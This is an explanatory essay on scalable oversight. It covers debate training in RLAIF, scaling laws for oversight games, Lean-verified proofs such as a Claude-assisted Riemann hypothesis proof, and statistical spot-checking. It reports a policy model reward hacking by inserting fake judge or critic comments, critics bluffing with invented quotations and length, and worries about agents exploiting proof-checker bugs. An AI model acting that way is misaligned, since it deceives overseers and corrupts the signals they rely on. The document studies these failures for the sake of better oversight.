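Training a model on a judge's labels is harder than labelling a fixed set of answers, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two-thirds of the problems itself. They compared training on the judge's opinion of each solution with training in which a second copy of the model also criticised the solution. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

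Without a critic, the model soon learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments into its solutions as if the judge or a critic had written them. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this about 90 per cent of the time. Its rewards kept rising as its answers got worse. With a critic, the model didn't do this, and its accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent, which was slightly higher than the peak of 72.6 per cent without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent.

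The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the best moment.

Critics also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials without a word limit, their criticisms grew longer and won almost every time because the judge favoured long responses. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) see a basic tension in debate, which gives models a reason to be persuasive even when that conflicts with finding the truth. They propose a collaborative alternative.

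Kenton's group also compared recognising an error with showing it to a judge in a version of the test. They used the true answers to train one critic to label solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do so accurately, which showed that the model could recognise errors. They rewarded another critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect this was because the judge responded too little or too inconsistently to the critic's arguments.

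### How oversight fares as the gap widens

Kenton's group then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Training without a critic now went wrong even faster. Critics bluffed, often inventing quotations from the solution they were attacking, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the first model reply to the criticism made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge, for which the reply had made no difference. Extra rounds may therefore help more as the judge gets weaker, although the models used the reply partly for bold type, capital letters and accusations.

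Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

so a gap of 400 points means winning about one game in eleven. The researchers gave models a rating for general ability and another for their performance in each of four oversight games, one of which was debate. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did no better at winning over the judge.

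This is encouraging because it suggests a judge could keep up by improving. But the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and a more capable judge may know more of the answers before the debate.

One proposal for overseeing very capable systems is a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. Engels and colleagues estimated how often this would succeed in four games when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer. Debate had the highest estimated success rate, at about 52 per cent, and the other three games ranged from 9 to 14 per cent. In all four, success became less likely as the final system grew stronger.

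Other results suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. In Kenton's 2024 experiments, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker than them. A judge equal to the debaters has little to learn from them, and a much weaker one can't assess what they say. Carro's model judges roughly fit this pattern, with Gemma-3-4B losing the most accuracy, but the human judges improved even though they probably knew the least about the subjects compared with the debaters. Carro and colleagues treat the pattern as tentative because they didn't vary the gap deliberately, and people and models differ in more than ability.

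Kenton's judge and debaters also came from the same family of models and had similar training. This setup is much like a developer using last year's model to judge this year's, but unlike a person judging a system far more capable than any expert. Debate could fail in the latter case in ways that these experiments could not reveal.

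## Checking an answer without understanding the reasons

Judges in the debate experiments had to decide which arguments to believe. Overseers can avoid that decision on some problems, because a mechanical test shows whether the answer is right, however strange the method that found it. For example, they can check a proposed divisor of a large number by dividing. If people could check most AI output this way, overseers would need good tests and hardly any teaching. Mathematicians have taken this approach furthest, and in November 2026 they accepted a proof that nobody yet fully understood.

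### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians and uses it mainly for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

A Lean file might state that every number divisible by 4 is even, defining "n is divisible by 4" as n = 4k for some whole number k, and "n is even" as n = 2m for some whole number m. The proof has to supply m. If it gives m = 2k, Lean confirms that 4k = 2 × 2k and accepts the proof. Lean would reject m = 3k. Checking the proof doesn't require finding m or knowing why anyone cares about even numbers.

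A small component called the kernel does the final checking. Each step must follow by fixed rules from a definition, an earlier theorem or one of a few axioms. Checking a longer proof takes more time but no more understanding. A debate judge who has time to check only one step can miss the flaw in an obfuscated argument, but the kernel catches it because it checks every step.

### Seventeen million lines

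The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Formally, it is about the zeros of the zeta function, the points where that function equals zero. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero should have real part ½. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out what this would mean for counting primes. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for primes up to x is always less than

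√x × ln x / (8π)

once x reaches 2,657. For a million, this limit is about 550.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written, with no ordinary paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Even at two minutes a page, reading it would take about four years of full-time work. Alpöge himself had not yet mastered much of the mathematics it used.

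The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these checkers took less than 28 minutes. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. The results assume only Lean's three standard axioms.

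A checker can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to. His own checker, con-leche, was one of those that accepted the Riemann proof. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false one.

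On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted an ordinary proof of the same hypothesis. Torres describes it as a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. A reader can miss a bad step in a long proof for months, so a certificate from several checkers is much better evidence that a theorem is true.

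### What people still had to read

The checkers establish that the code proves a particular formal statement. People have to decide whether that statement says what they meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

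In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the error will come to light. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse. Suppose the author requires a, b and c to be positive but accidentally also requires c to be smaller than a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ is obviously larger than cⁿ, and a proof of a few lines would pass every check without proving Fermat's theorem.

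For the Riemann hypothesis, this part of the job was small. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of the code's 175,187 files contain the whole claim. The statement to be proved was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. More than a year before the proof, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that produced the statement. Two tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have altered it.

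Other statements are much harder to vet. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A statement that left a group off the list would be false and therefore impossible to prove. A proof is therefore good evidence against errors that make the statement false, but little evidence against errors that leave it true but weaker than intended.

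OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those 290, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, so this isn't cheating, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily be misled.

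A checked proof may also differ from the explanation published with it. Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. The certificate covered only the Lean proof, so it was not evidence that the written argument was sound.

### What mathematicians have learned from the proof

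They could use the result immediately, even if nobody knew why the hypothesis is true. Schoenfeld's limit on the error would hold unconditionally, as would many other theorems that assume the hypothesis.

Understanding has come more slowly. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a proof that passed the computer's check would very probably satisfy him too, but added, "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet." In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results announced that day by how well people had digested them, and put this one last.

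Readers did find the outline quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest shows that certain sums over prime numbers stay within a limit throughout some very long ranges. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line at ½ would eventually push such a sum over the limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function to exclude zeros to the left.

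Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. So two days after the announcement, a specialist could understand how the hypothesis follows from those claims, but still had to rely on the Lean code for the claims themselves.

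On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a version of the code with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, so nobody had to vet the statements again, and Rubinstein reports that all six checkers accepted it. Sernau's group also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, so the shorter version is evidently not the easier one for people to study.

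MYCIN's rules failed to teach because they omitted their reasons. The Lean proof contains every logical step from the axioms to the conclusion, but it also fails to teach. A reader can't tell which of its million or so definitions and theorems contain the new ideas and which are routine, so the guides are valuable because they leave out nearly all of them.

### The medallists' objection

Two months before the Riemann proof, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

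A proxy is something people measure because it usually accompanies what they want. In the past, solving a famous problem was a reliable proxy for having new ideas, because nobody could do it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until they could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce solutions faster than anyone can do this work, and that students will lose problems that would have taught them how to think.

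In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is the point, but argues that people can extract it from an AI's proof afterwards, as they have had to do with human proofs too long for any one person to absorb. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests giving mathematicians academic credit for a good "motivated explanation" of a result, similar to the credit they have received for proving one.

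The Riemann proof bears out the medallists' claim that a solution no longer guarantees understanding. The quick work on its outline gives Nguyen some support. But the proof attracted volunteers within hours because the problem is the most famous in mathematics, and OpenAI's 722 papers will not all get that attention.

If a theorem's statement is trusted, a certificate is enough for an overseer to decide whether to rely on that single theorem, even without understanding why it is true. But people could write the trusted statement in this case only because they already understood the zeta function well. As AI systems move into subjects that people know less about, fewer people will be able to tell whether a formal statement captures what they wanted.

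### Checking parts of a claim by hand

Few arguments outside mathematics are written in Lean. Zhang and colleagues ask when someone can safely accept a model's claim after checking only parts of it. They call their aim "verifiability without transparency". The person cannot see inside the model and doesn't need to know how it reached the claim, but each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies.

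In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, then repeatedly picks one at random and checks it against the records. If there are 20 requirements and one fails, each pick has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. The example makes the guarantee easy to see, but random checking saves no work here, because the organiser would need 59 picks to bring the risk of missing the conflict below 5 per cent and could check the whole list in 20.

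Random checks save work when a single error affects many of the possible checks. Zhang and colleagues mention Rūsiņš Freivalds's test of whether multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The checker writes down a random list r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. The results always match if C is right, but match at most half the time if C has a wrong entry. This is because changing the digit of r that multiplies the wrong entry changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, so at most one of the digit's two values can make them equal. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

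People also make mistakes while checking. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a properly done check, and c the lowest chance that the person does the check properly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check, and rejects the claim if any check fails. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim to at most 5 per cent, the person accepts only when the score reaches 20. A false claim passes each check with probability at most q̄, and a failure reduces the score to zero, so a false claim's score does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, the same limit as for a gambler who starts a fair game with one pound and tries to reach 20 pounds.

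The table applies their formulas to five rounds of Freivalds's test, where q is ½.

| Chance of doing each check properly | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1% | 100% |
| 99% | 3.3% | 95% |
| 95% | 4.0% | 77% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 59% |

As with the 100-step argument, careless checking mostly harms true claims.

A reviewer will also want to follow up on suspicious answers, which gives the model some influence over what gets checked next. The guarantee still holds if every round has a fixed chance of using a random check instead, though evidence then builds up more slowly.

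All this depends on knowing q and c, which Zhang and colleagues leave to be worked out for each application. The structure of the task can determine q, as it does for schedules and tables. Finding c would take experiments with people, and they ran none. In their simulations, a second language model checked answers to difficult science and general knowledge questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers it accepted without asking for changes were more accurate than the rest.

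### Tasks without a test

The theory covers only claims that are definitely true or false. Many tasks have no such claim to check, because nobody has fully specified what would count as success. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The developer also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input.

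For sorting, those two conditions are enough. Nobody has a complete list of conditions for a good treatment plan or a worthwhile research project, and a system trained to pass an incomplete list may learn to give answers that meet every condition on it but are still wrong, like the empty output. The experiment by Wen and colleagues showed this on a small scale, with faulty programs that passed every test their evaluators wrote. A person has to notice that a condition is missing before they can add it, and that usually takes some knowledge of the subject.

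Other claims are definitely true or false, but nobody can find out which in time. For example, there are no records yet to check whether a new drug will reduce deaths over five years, so doctors may rely on a quicker measure, such as blood pressure. But a drug can lower blood pressure without saving lives, and a system that learns from the quicker measure will favour such a drug as readily as one that saves lives.

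Many of these tasks still have parts that a computer can check. A hospital could have a program prove that every gentamicin dose follows the hospital's formula. But the right dose depends partly on how well the patient's kidneys clear the drug. If the formula ignores this, the doses will still pass the check, and a physician will catch the mistake only by knowing why kidney function matters.
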